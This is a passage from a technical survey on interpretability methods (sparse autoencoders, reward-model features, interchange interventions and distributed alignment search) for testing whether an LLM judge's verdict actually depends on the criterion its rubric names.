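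The size and permanence of the damage depended on who had trained the SAE. With the LlamaScope family of SAEs, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96% to 98% of the time. With two other families, the effect lasted, even when Cho and colleagues compared features for the same word in the same base model. The choice of SAE could therefore determine whether an experimenter concludes that a representation is essential or redundant. Results for accuracy, which is much harder to define than a word, are probably no more stable. Repeating an audit with a second SAE or a probe would show whether the result depends on this choice.

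Published benchmark scores are of limited help in choosing an SAE. Chanin examined SAEBench, a widely used set of tests. One of them, Spurious Correlation Removal, resembles the problem of separating accuracy from confidence. In this test, a probe learns to recognise a profession from biased data, such as data in which every doctor is a man. The tester then removes the SAE features most associated with gender and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears.

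Chanin ran a version of the test on synthetic data, where the true features are known and one can build a perfect SAE. With 10 features removed (the usual setting), scores rose with the true quality of the SAE (rank correlation 0.65), but the perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 features removed, better SAEs tended to score worse (−0.64). A related test checks whether removing the features for one class leaves similar classes unaffected, and its scores had almost no correlation with true quality at the usual setting (−0.03).

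The most reliable test was sparse probing, which measures how well a few SAE features predict a label. Features can do well on this test without distinguishing the label from properties that usually occur with it. An SAE that scores well may still have no feature that separates accurate answers from confident ones, so the experimenter has to test the chosen features directly.

### Reward models with labelled features

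Features are easier to connect to the score in a reward model, which outputs a single number, than in a judge that writes its verdict. If the score is a dot product w · h, and an SAE rebuilds the final activation h as b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, then

score ≈ w · b + f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + …

A feature with strength 4 and w · d = 0.2 adds 0.8 to the score, however the feature is labeled. *reward-lens* calculates w · d for every feature without running the model again. The sum of the features' contributions leaves some of the variation in reward unexplained, because the SAE's reconstruction is imperfect.

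Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model, SARM, whose score is a weighted sum of SAE features. They cut Llama 3 models off at the middle layer, attached an SAE encoder there, and trained a weight for each feature on human preferences. The best version of SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, slightly above GPT-4.1's 72.3.

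The features cause SARM's score, but their labels are less certain. GPT-4o wrote the labels after reading passages that activated each feature. It labelled one positively weighted feature as ethical considerations, but the examples for that feature include "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." That sentence is polite but has little to do with ethics. The feature may respond to a courteous style that often accompanies ethical advice.

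To test control over the model, the team picked the feature most associated with safe answers and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for the preferred answers to safety questions rose, while the distribution of all other scores barely changed. This intervention changes a weight in the final sum but not the activations. Increasing a positive weight raises the score wherever the feature is active, so the direction of the change follows from arithmetic. The experiment does add evidence that the feature is active mainly on the intended answers. That evidence is incomplete because the comparison group combined rejected answers to safety questions with answers on every other subject, so a shift in the rejected ones could have gone unnoticed.

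Replacing the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered the score on RewardBench 2 from 73.6 to 68.4. The SAE features therefore helped, but a reward model can perform fairly well without features that anyone has selected or named.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, started from ordinary reward models and looked for features related to safety. For each feature, they added up its activations on the chosen answers (h⁺) and on the rejected answers (h⁻) in a safety dataset and calculated

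s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features and keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. If h⁺ is 900, h⁻ is 300 and C is 200, then s is 600/1,400, or about 0.43. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest positive or negative scores for relevance to safety, from 1 to 5, and the team kept the 32 that received a 5. On a random sample of 500 features, people gave the same rating as GPT-4o more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than 2 points.

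A feature can be relevant to safety without representing safe behaviour. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as capturing content that promotes harmful or discriminatory material, but the feature's reported score is +0.59, which means it was more active on the chosen, safer answers. If the sign is right, the feature may respond to any discussion of harm, including refusals that explain what is wrong with a request.

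Shi and colleagues used the 32 features to rank the training pairs. They reversed the labels of the pairs in which the chosen answer looked safest by this measure and trained new reward models on the altered data. Safety scores fell substantially, while scores for ordinary chat changed little. Removing the lowest-ranked pairs improved safety scores. Because these experiments change the training data, they show that the features are useful for finding pairs from which a reward model learns about safety, but not that the original reward model's scores depended on those features. A separate safety classifier might find many of the same pairs without using the reward model's activations.

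*SteerRM* (2026) identifies SAE features related to formatting by comparing answers with the same content in different formats. It then suppresses those features in an existing reward model's activations while the model processes an answer.

| Work | What the experimenters changed | What a different score can show |
|---|---|---|
| SARM | the weight of one feature in the final sum | where that feature is active |
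| SAFER | labels or examples in the training data | which examples matter for training |
| *SteerRM* | feature strengths while the model reads | whether the existing model's score depends on those features |

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) notes that neither SARM nor SAFER addresses how an existing reward model behaves when someone rewords an answer without changing its meaning. Testing this is one of the most basic checks for a feature meant to represent a rubric's criterion.

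### Legal factors as criteria defined in advance

A label written after reading a feature's examples can always be adjusted to fit them. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, avoided this by starting from 26 factors that legal experts had already defined for trade secret disputes. One factor is that the plaintiff took no security measures, and another is that someone could have learned the information by reverse engineering. These factors resemble the items of a detailed rubric.

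A language model wrote short passages that each expressed one factor, in varied industries and styles, and two other models checked the labels. A blind human audit matched the labels on 217 of 220 passages. The researchers then ran the passages through three open models and tested whether SAE features could predict which factor was present. The table shows the average AUC at each model's middle layer.

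| Features used | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at random | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.578 |
| Best single feature | 0.944 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| Best five features | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.986 |

The researchers selected the features on one set of passages and tested them on another, so luck in the search doesn't explain these results. The gap between random and selected features also shows that the information is concentrated in a few places.

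The features may still have tracked typical wording. A simple classifier that counted only words and word pairs was also nearly perfect. Both sets of passages came from the same generation procedure, so phrases such as "no access controls" could identify a factor in either set. Zhang and Ashley recommend testing passages that change the legal facts but keep the wording, such as one in which somebody other than the plaintiff took the security measures.

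Some features also failed to separate factors that a lawyer would keep apart. In Qwen3-1.7B, the best feature for "the information could be reverse-engineered" was also the best for "the defendant actually reverse-engineered it". This feature seems to represent the topic of reverse engineering. If a rubric awarded a point for establishing that the defendant reverse-engineered the information, a judge that relied on this feature might award the point to an answer that only showed it was possible.

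The study is entirely predictive. The models read the passages without judging anything, and the researchers left interventions to future work. The results identify candidate features for 26 expert criteria, but each candidate would still need to pass the tests on related properties and on its effect before it could count as the criterion.

### Criteria with no single feature

"Helpfulness" may have no feature of its own. A helpful answer might be relevant, complete, clear and suited to the reader, and a judge could represent each of these separately and combine them only when it forms a verdict. Even a narrow criterion can involve several features. Chanin's example is that a model might recognise the letter L with one feature for the capital and another for the lower case. In the legal study, a single feature identified whether the defendant used restricted materials with an AUC of 0.861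 in Qwen3-1.7B, and using five features raised this to 0.970.

The natural response is to test a set of features or a subspace, meaning all the directions one can make by combining a few chosen ones. Projection extends to several directions q₁, …, qₖ at once, provided that they have length one and are at right angles to each other:

h′ = h − (h · q₁)q₁ − … − (h · qₖ)qₖ.

If removing the whole subspace stops the scores from depending on helpfulness, the subspace mattered, even if removing any one direction had little effect. Removing directions together also helps with absorption and with components that compensate for each other, provided the set includes the relevant ones.

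However, larger sets of directions are more likely to include some that represent properties other than the criterion. Among a hundred directions chosen because they predict helpfulness, some will probably represent length or tone. Comparisons with random sets and with sets chosen for other properties, such as length or tone, therefore matter even more than they do for a single direction. Fixing the size of the set in advance also helps, because adding directions until the verdict changes would eventually succeed with almost any criterion.

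Disagreement about what a word like "helpful" means is harder to handle. Suppose a judge represents completeness and brevity as perpendicular directions. One reader counts only completeness as helpful, so their direction for helpfulness is (1, 0). Another values both equally, so theirs is (0.71, 0.71). The cosine between the two is 0.71, well below the usual threshold of 0.90, so a feature that matched one reader's meaning perfectly would not count as a match for the other's.

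Both readers' directions lie in the plane formed by completeness and brevity, so a test of the whole plane would cover both. But the plane also contains (−1, 0), which rewards incomplete answers. Showing that a judge uses the plane therefore would not show how it weighs the two properties, which is what the readers disagree about. Measuring the effect of each direction separately would show which reader the judge is closer to.

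Rubric writers can reduce the problem by replacing "helpful" with more specific items, as the physicians did for HealthBench. Researchers can then look for a representation of each item and separately check the rule that combines them. If the rubric keeps the word "helpful", researchers can collect ratings from several people and test the candidate features against each person's ratings. Averaging the ratings first could produce a direction that matches nobody's idea of helpfulness.

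## How could one test whether a verdict runs through the named criterion?

Suppose an experimenter has found a feature in a judge's activations that tracks accuracy, not just confidence or length. Steering along that feature shows that it can change the score, but the judge may not use it when reaching a verdict without steering. A more direct test is to take the feature's value from the judge's run on one answer, insert it into the run on another, and check whether the score changes as it would if the judge decided by accuracy. Repeating the swap under a different rubric shows whether the rubric controls how much that value affects the score.

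No published study appears to have done all of this with an LLM judge. The separate methods exist, though, and researchers could combine them.

### Swapping a value between two runs

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the central method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that it computes x + y and then adds z. To test whether a certain location holds x + y, one runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the activation at that location with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output changes from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the location held only x, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

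This is an interchange intervention. It works like patching, but a hypothesised algorithm predicts the exact output after each swap. If the network and the algorithm agree after every possible swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that stays correct when someone intervenes. Real networks rarely agree perfectly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy:

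IIA = (1/N) Σ 1[network's output after the swap = algorithm's output after the swap].

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, calls the algorithm's output after the swap the counterfactual label.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to BERT, an early language model, after training it to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences contained several words such as "every" and "no", and the hypothesised algorithm worked out the relations between matching phrases before combining those relations. Using probes, the team found information about one such relation at nearly every location they tried. When they made swaps, however, only a few of those locations affected the answer in the way the algorithm required.

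The simplest hypothesis is that a judge's score depends on an internal value for accuracy. The table shows what should happen to the score of a base answer when an experimenter replaces that value with the one from a donor answer.

| Base answer | Donor answer | Score if the value is accuracy | Score if the value is really length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, long | Inaccurate, short | falls | falls |
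| Accurate, long | Accurate, short | unchanged | falls |
| Inaccurate, short | Accurate, long | rises | rises |
| Inaccurate, short | Inaccurate, long | unchanged | rises |

Only the second and fourth rows distinguish accuracy from length. But a feature with no effect would pass both and so reach an IIA of 50%. Geiger and colleagues therefore identify "impactful" pairs, in which the algorithm's output should change. A test of a judge needs these pairs as well as pairs in which the output should stay the same.

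The size of the change matters too. If correcting an error in the text raises the score by 0.4, swapping in the accuracy value from the corrected answer should also raise the score by about 0.4. A rise of 0.3 would mean that about three quarters of the correction's effect runs through the feature.

An average also doesn't show where the hypothesis fails. An overall IIA of 0.70 could combine 1.00 on medical answers with 0.40 on an equal number of history answers. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) sorts inputs into groups within which swaps work as predicted, then trains a classifier to identify a new input's group.

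### Searching for the right directions

Swapping individual neurons can fail even when the network uses exactly the hypothesised value. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) give a small example in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. A network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers True only if both are 1. It rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, so each of its two neurons holds a mixture of both, and it answers True when their values add up to more than 1.8.

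If the first neuron held only the first input, copying its value from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) would produce True, since both inputs would now be 1. The neurons actually add up to 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer is False. If the experimenter rotates the activations back by 20 degrees before the swap, each coordinate holds one input. The same swap gives a total of 1.88, and the answer is True.

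Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such a rotation automatically. It rotates the activations, swaps a few of the rotated coordinates, rotates the result back and lets the run finish. An optimiser adjusts the rotation until the outputs match the counterfactual labels as often as possible, while the network's own weights stay fixed. For a single direction d of length one, the swap is

h′ = h + ((s − h) · d)d,

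where h is the activation for the base answer and s is the one for the donor. The experimenter must choose how many coordinates to swap. Boundless DAS, a variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns that number as well.

The 2023 paper also shows that a perfect result can be misleading. DAS found a subspace in BERT, with an IIA of 1.00, that seemed to represent whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But a second search split that subspace almost perfectly (0.97 to 0.98) into two parts that represented the words themselves. Swapping the subspace had carried both words across, and later layers could still work out the relation between them. A rival hypothesis, that BERT stored only the identity of the first word, scored up to 0.96 at the same layer, so even a high IIA does not rule out other algorithms.

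A judge's apparent accuracy feature could have the same flaw. It might hold the dose in the answer and the correct dose, but not the result of comparing them. Donors on other subjects would help expose this. Copying the value "inaccurate" from an answer about the French Revolution should lower the score of a medical answer, but copying a pair of dates should not.

Feldhus and colleagues used Boundless DAS inside judges and found a one-dimensional "judgment direction". In Gemma-3-12B, steering along it in a single attention head changed the similarity rating for two sentences from 3 to 4. This required a shift of roughly half to all of the difference that naturally occurs between the two prompts in a pair. The direction represents the judge's overall assessment, so it doesn't show which criteria the assessment came from.

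### Can the search create the effect?

DAS chooses the rotation whose swaps best produce the desired outputs, so success on its training pairs is weak evidence. A single direction in a layer with 4,096 numbers per token has 4,095 adjustable values, far more than the number of pairs in most experiments. Some of the 2023 paper's near-perfect scores on a task about whether pairs of objects match were measured on training pairs.

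A fitted direction can even connect two things that are unrelated in the network's normal operation. Suppose a judge's activations consist of two numbers. The first is +1 for an accurate answer and −1 for an inaccurate one, but has no effect on the score. The second is 0 for every real answer, but setting it to 1 would raise the score by 1. The judge therefore gives every real answer the same score.

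An optimiser searching for a direction that makes accuracy raise the score would return the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71). The base answer is inaccurate, at (−1, 0), and the donor is accurate, at (1, 0). Swapping along the diagonal adds (1, 1) to the base and moves it to (0, 1), which raises the score by 1. The experimenter would conclude that the judge uses accuracy, though accuracy never changed the score of a real answer.

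Geiger and colleagues ran distributed alignment search (DAS) on randomly initialised networks that performed at chance. DAS could not raise interchange intervention accuracy in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They take this as evidence that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. But language models also have very large layers, so an audit of a judge needs its own check, such as running the same search with shuffled counterfactual labels.

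Defenders of fitted subspaces can also test the direction on pairs, subjects and rubrics that weren't used in the search, or swap a larger subspace that contains the direction. If the judge used accuracy, copying more of the donor's activation would normally preserve the effect. In the example, though, copying both numbers gives (1, 0), a natural activation, and the effect disappears.

Alternatively, the experimenter can use the difference between the average activations on accurate and inaccurate answers. This calculation does not use the score, so it cannot select a direction for its effect on the score, but it can still pick up a confound such as length. Finding the same effect with both methods would be more convincing than finding it with only one, because the methods fail for different reasons.

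### The closest existing experiment

In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) intervened on directions for individual rubric criteria. They studied 25 base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, with up to 10.3 billion parameters. The models scored answers from an English test for college students in Taiwan. Llama 3.3 70B damaged 26 high-scoring answers on one criterion at a time, such as grammar or vocabulary, producing 104 new versions. Two trained graders correctly named the damaged criterion every time, but this doesn't rule out other changes to the answers.

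For each criterion, the team subtracted the average activation on damaged answers from the average on the originals. They then steered the models along that direction while the models scored damaged answers. Directions for five of the six criteria raised the expected score. But when an answer had damaged grammar, the grammar direction raised the score barely more than the direction for another criterion did. Across all criteria, the matching direction raised the score by an average of 0.0074 points more than a non-matching one, or 1.74% of its effect. Even for the most reliably measured quarter of the directions, the advantage was only 8.3%.

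Huang and colleagues conclude that the directions act as one shared control, but a judge with completely separate criteria could produce the same result. Suppose a judge adds a grammar value to a vocabulary value to get an overall score. Raising either value by 0.3 raises the score by 0.3, whichever criterion the answer is weak on. The direction that matches the weak criterion would have an advantage only if the values interacted, for example if the answer had already earned all the available credit for vocabulary.

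The team also removed the axis that all the directions shared and found that the remainders moved the score about as much as a random direction did. The additive judge could also produce this result. If grammar is (1, 0) and vocabulary is (0, 1), their shared axis is (0.71, 0.71), which is the direction that determines the total. Removing it from the grammar direction leaves (0.5, −0.5). Adding this remainder raises grammar by 0.5, lowers vocabulary by 0.5 and leaves the score unchanged.

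A shared control may still be the right explanation, since the grammar and vocabulary directions overlapped, with a similarity of 0.49 after correction for noise. To distinguish a shared control from an additive judge, one could ask the model for a grammar score in one run and a vocabulary score in another. If the judge uses separate criteria, the grammar direction should mainly affect the grammar score. The study used the same grading prompt for every model, so it could not test this or show whether the rubric controls the weight of a criterion.

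### Steps of a full test

A complete test of an accuracy rubric could proceed as follows:

1. Define the criterion. State what counts as accurate, and how small an effect on the score would count as no effect.
2. Write pairs of answers in which accuracy varies independently of length, confidence and familiarity.
3. Find features for accuracy and for its main rivals in one set of pairs, and validate them on another.
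4. Swap each feature between runs on new pairs, in both directions, and record the change in the expected rating.
5. Compare the results with swaps of random directions, of unrelated features and of accuracy values that should make no difference.
6. Replace accuracy in the rubric with another criterion and repeat the swaps on the same answers.
7. Repeat the whole test with other wordings, other subjects and a second way of finding the features.

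The experimenter should predict the effect of each edit before seeing any scores. *SoK* (2026), on grading legal exam answers, recommends this for behavioural tests. Padding must not raise the score, a defensible alternative argument must keep its credit, and an answer that loses a decisive reason must lose points. The same variants can supply the donors and base answers for swaps.

The choice of pair also determines what a swap tests. In multiple-choice questions, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) changes either the correct option's symbol or its content, and these changes test different parts of the computation. For a judge that compares answers A and B, reversing their order would mainly show where the judge keeps track of the labels. To study accuracy, the experimenter should keep the order fixed and change which answer is accurate.

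The right layer to patch depends on the judge's format. When Mukherjee and Sitaram patched judges that compare two answers, the verdict first changed reliably about 58% of the way through the layers. In judges that score single answers against a rubric, the decision formed 90% to 100% of the way through. Patching near the end may only copy the finished score, so the experimenter should look for the criterion in earlier layers.

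Swapping the entire activation at the chosen layer and positions also helps, because it gives a reference against which to compare the effects of individual features. If two answers' scores differ by 1.5 points and the full swap moves the score by only 0.9, at least some of the difference must pass through other positions, and no feature at the chosen positions can be expected to explain all of it.

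Changing the rubric introduces problems of its own. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that when a judge assesses several criteria in one pass, its verdict on one may depend on which others are present. Using a rubric with a single criterion avoids this. The original and changed rubrics should also have the same format and roughly the same length.

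If the rubric comes after the answer in the prompt, the activations on the answer's words are identical under both rubrics, because a language model computes the activations at each token only from that token and the text before it. Any difference in how the judge uses those activations must arise at later tokens. If the judge normally sees the rubric first, the experimenter should test that order too.

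### Dividing up a difference in scores

Suppose a rubric names only accuracy, and a judge gives answer A an expected rating of 4.2 and answer B 2.7. A is accurate and long, while B is inaccurate and short. The experimenter inserts B's values for the accuracy and length features into the run on A, first separately and then together.

| Value taken from B | New rating for A | Drop | Share of the 1.5 points |
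|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.90 | 0.30 | 20% |
| Length | 3.45 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Both | 3.15 | 1.05 | 70% |

The remaining 0.45 points, or 30%, are unexplained. They could come from tone, some other property, or parts of the judge's representation of accuracy that the feature misses. A clean edit to the text can help separate these possibilities. If introducing B's error into A without changing A's length lowers A's rating by 0.4, then about 0.1 of the unexplained difference is probably due to accuracy. Either way, the judge gives length much more weight than a rubric about accuracy allows.

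The shares add up here because swapping both features lowers the rating by the sum of the separate drops. They would not add up if the features interacted. Suppose that swapping both lowers the rating by 1.25, to 2.95, while the separate drops stay the same. Accuracy is then worth 0.30 points in a long answer (4.20 − 3.90) and 0.50 in a short one (3.45 − 2.95), perhaps because the judge misses some errors in longer answers. Accuracy's share is now 20% if the experimenter swaps accuracy in a long answer and 33% in a short one.

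One can report both figures or average them. The average effect is 0.40 for accuracy and 0.85 for length (the mean of 0.75 and 0.95), which add up to the joint effect of 1.25. The averages summarize the effects, but the separate figures show more about how the judge works. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a related kind of averaging to correct a model that scores steps in mathematical solutions. It estimates a step's score with a suspect SAE feature present and absent, and takes a weighted average of the two estimates.

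*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan and Arbour, 2026) shows that interactions affect the standard patching measure in general. The measured effect of one component includes a term for how much that effect depends on the state of the other components. In a well-studied GPT-2 circuit, the measure made some components look irrelevant when their importance depended on other components, and it overstated the importance of others. The interaction term grows with the distance between the original and patched activations, and is negligible if the model behaves almost linearly between them. Pairs of similar answers should therefore give shares with a sum closer to the total effect.

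### Naming a different criterion

The experimenter now replaces accuracy with concision in the rubric and repeats the swaps on the same two answers. The table shows how many points each feature contributes to A's lead over B, for the judge in the example and for a hypothetical judge that follows the new rubric.

| Contribution | Accuracy rubric | Concision rubric, same judge | Concision rubric, faithful judge |
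|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy feature | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Length feature | 0.75 | 0.72 | −0.90 |
| Unexplained | 0.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A's lead over B | 1.50 | 1.50 | −0.90 |

In the first judge, accuracy's share falls only from 20% to 18%, so the rubric has little effect on its weight. A rubric about concision should count answer A's length against it, but the judge still rewards the longer answer almost as much as before. A behavioural audit that reverses a criterion could reveal the same lack of response in the verdicts, as it did for Bagaria and colleagues, but it could not show which internal values kept their weight.

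Comparisons between rubrics should use points rather than shares, because shares can mislead when the total difference changes. If A's lead had shrunk from 1.5 points to 0.6 while accuracy still contributed 0.3, accuracy's share would have risen from 20% to 50%. For the faithful judge, accuracy's share of a negative lead would be −3%, which means very little.

When accuracy contributes less to the score, the judge may still be assessing accuracy but giving it less weight, or it may no longer be assessing it. To tell which, the experimenter can take the accuracy value from a run under the accuracy rubric and insert it into a run under the concision rubric. If the score barely changes, the judge is giving accuracy less weight. If it changes a lot, the judge had computed a weaker accuracy value under the concision rubric. Both count as control by the rubric, but a developer who wanted to repair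 the judge would need to know which part was failing.

### What each pattern of results would support

| Result of the swaps | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy has a large effect when the rubric names it and little otherwise, and rival features have little effect | the judge is causally faithful on these answers |
| Accuracy has a large effect under every rubric | the judge uses accuracy but doesn't take its weight from the rubric |
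| Accuracy has a small, reliable effect and length a large one | the judge uses the criterion, but an unnamed property outweighs it |
| The accuracy feature changes ratings for accuracy, clarity and politeness equally | the feature represents general approval |
| The accuracy feature has no effect, but clean edits to accuracy change the score | the experimenter has missed the relevant feature, or other components compensate |
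| Neither the feature nor clean edits have an effect | the judge doesn't use accuracy on these answers |

The first interpretation requires swaps to have the predicted effects in both directions, on subjects the experimenter did not use to find the feature. Even then, the test supports it only for the answers and rubrics tested. A judge might use accuracy to compare a correct answer with one that contains a glaring mistake, but rely on style when both answers contain small errors.

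A null result for one feature doesn't rule out a large effect through others. If swapping an accuracy feature changes the score by 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09, the experiment rules out an effect above 0.09 only for that feature. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) notes the same limit. Its tests cast doubt on whether individual SAE features capture reasoning, but they don't rule out reasoning information that is spread over many features or stored in a nonlinear form.

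Redundant pathways can compensate for a swap and hide its effect, as they can with an ablation. *reward-lens* suggests that they are one reason direct contributions to the score did not predict the effects of patching in two reward models. Swapping the accuracy value at every layer where it appears, instead of at only one, makes this compensation less likely.

An edit that changes only the named criterion shows whether that criterion affects the score. If an edit to accuracy alone moves the score by 0.4 and the feature explains none of that change, the experimenter can swap whole activations to find which ones carry the effect, then look for a better feature there.

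A positive control also helps. Researchers can instruct the judge to score answers on something simple, such as whether they mention a particular city, and confirm that it does. If the same procedure cannot find an internal feature behind those scores, its failure to find one for accuracy is hardly informative.

### Reasoning judges, closed judges and stronger models

All these swaps are simplest in a judge that gives its score immediately. A judge that reasons first may detect an error while reading the answer, write "the dose is wrong" and later base its score on that sentence. The verdict then depends on the written words as well as the original accuracy value, so inserting a new value just before the score would leave most of the effect of those words in place.

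The experimenter can run the swap in two ways. In the first, the experimenter changes the accuracy value while the judge reads the answer, then lets the judge write new reasoning and a new score. In the second, the experimenter makes the same change but keeps the judge's original reasoning fixed. If the score falls by 1.2 in the first version and by 0.2 in the second, about 1.0 of the effect depends on changes in the written reasoning. The first version needs many runs because the reasoning can vary each time.

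*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) describes activation patching with the response held fixed, including in a Qwen model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Because the prompts could differ in length, the experimenters matched activations by their position in the response. In some examples, the patched model's output moved towards what it would have been under the other prompt. The same procedure would suit comparing two rubrics of different lengths.

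SAE features may also help connect written reasoning with internal computation. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses them to test chain-of-thought reasoning by intervention. The paper reports that, in Gemma-2-2B, its conclusions held with an SAE about four times as wide and with one that had fewer than half as many active features per token. The equivalent test for a reasoning judge would be to change the accuracy feature and check whether both what the judge writes about accuracy and the score it gives change.

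Outsiders often can't measure small changes in a closed judge's verdict, let alone run these swaps. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro returned a verdict and an explanation but no probability. If a judge's replies vary, an outsider can estimate its expected rating by running it repeatedly. With a standard deviation of 0.7 points between runs, it takes about 98 runs on each of two versions of an answer to measure the difference with a standard error of 0.1. Repeated runs improve a behavioural audit, but only the developer, or an auditor with access to the model's activations, can run the internal tests.

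Results from open models may not apply to closed ones. Mukherjee and Sitaram could intervene on only 41 of their 50 main judges, because the others did not expose the necessary parts or did not fit in memory. The largest model in which Feldhus and colleagues traced judging components had 27 billion parameters. They found that the larger models tended to route judgments through several equivalent pathways. Swapping one feature in such a model could therefore understate how much the model depends on the criterion, even if the same swap worked well in a smaller model.

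Researchers can run the test on several sizes of the same model family to check for a trend with size. They can also use an open model to make predictions about a closed one. If length outweighs accuracy inside the open judge, they can edit the length and accuracy of answers separately and see whether the closed judge's scores follow the same pattern. Agreement would make a similar internal cause more plausible but would not prove it.
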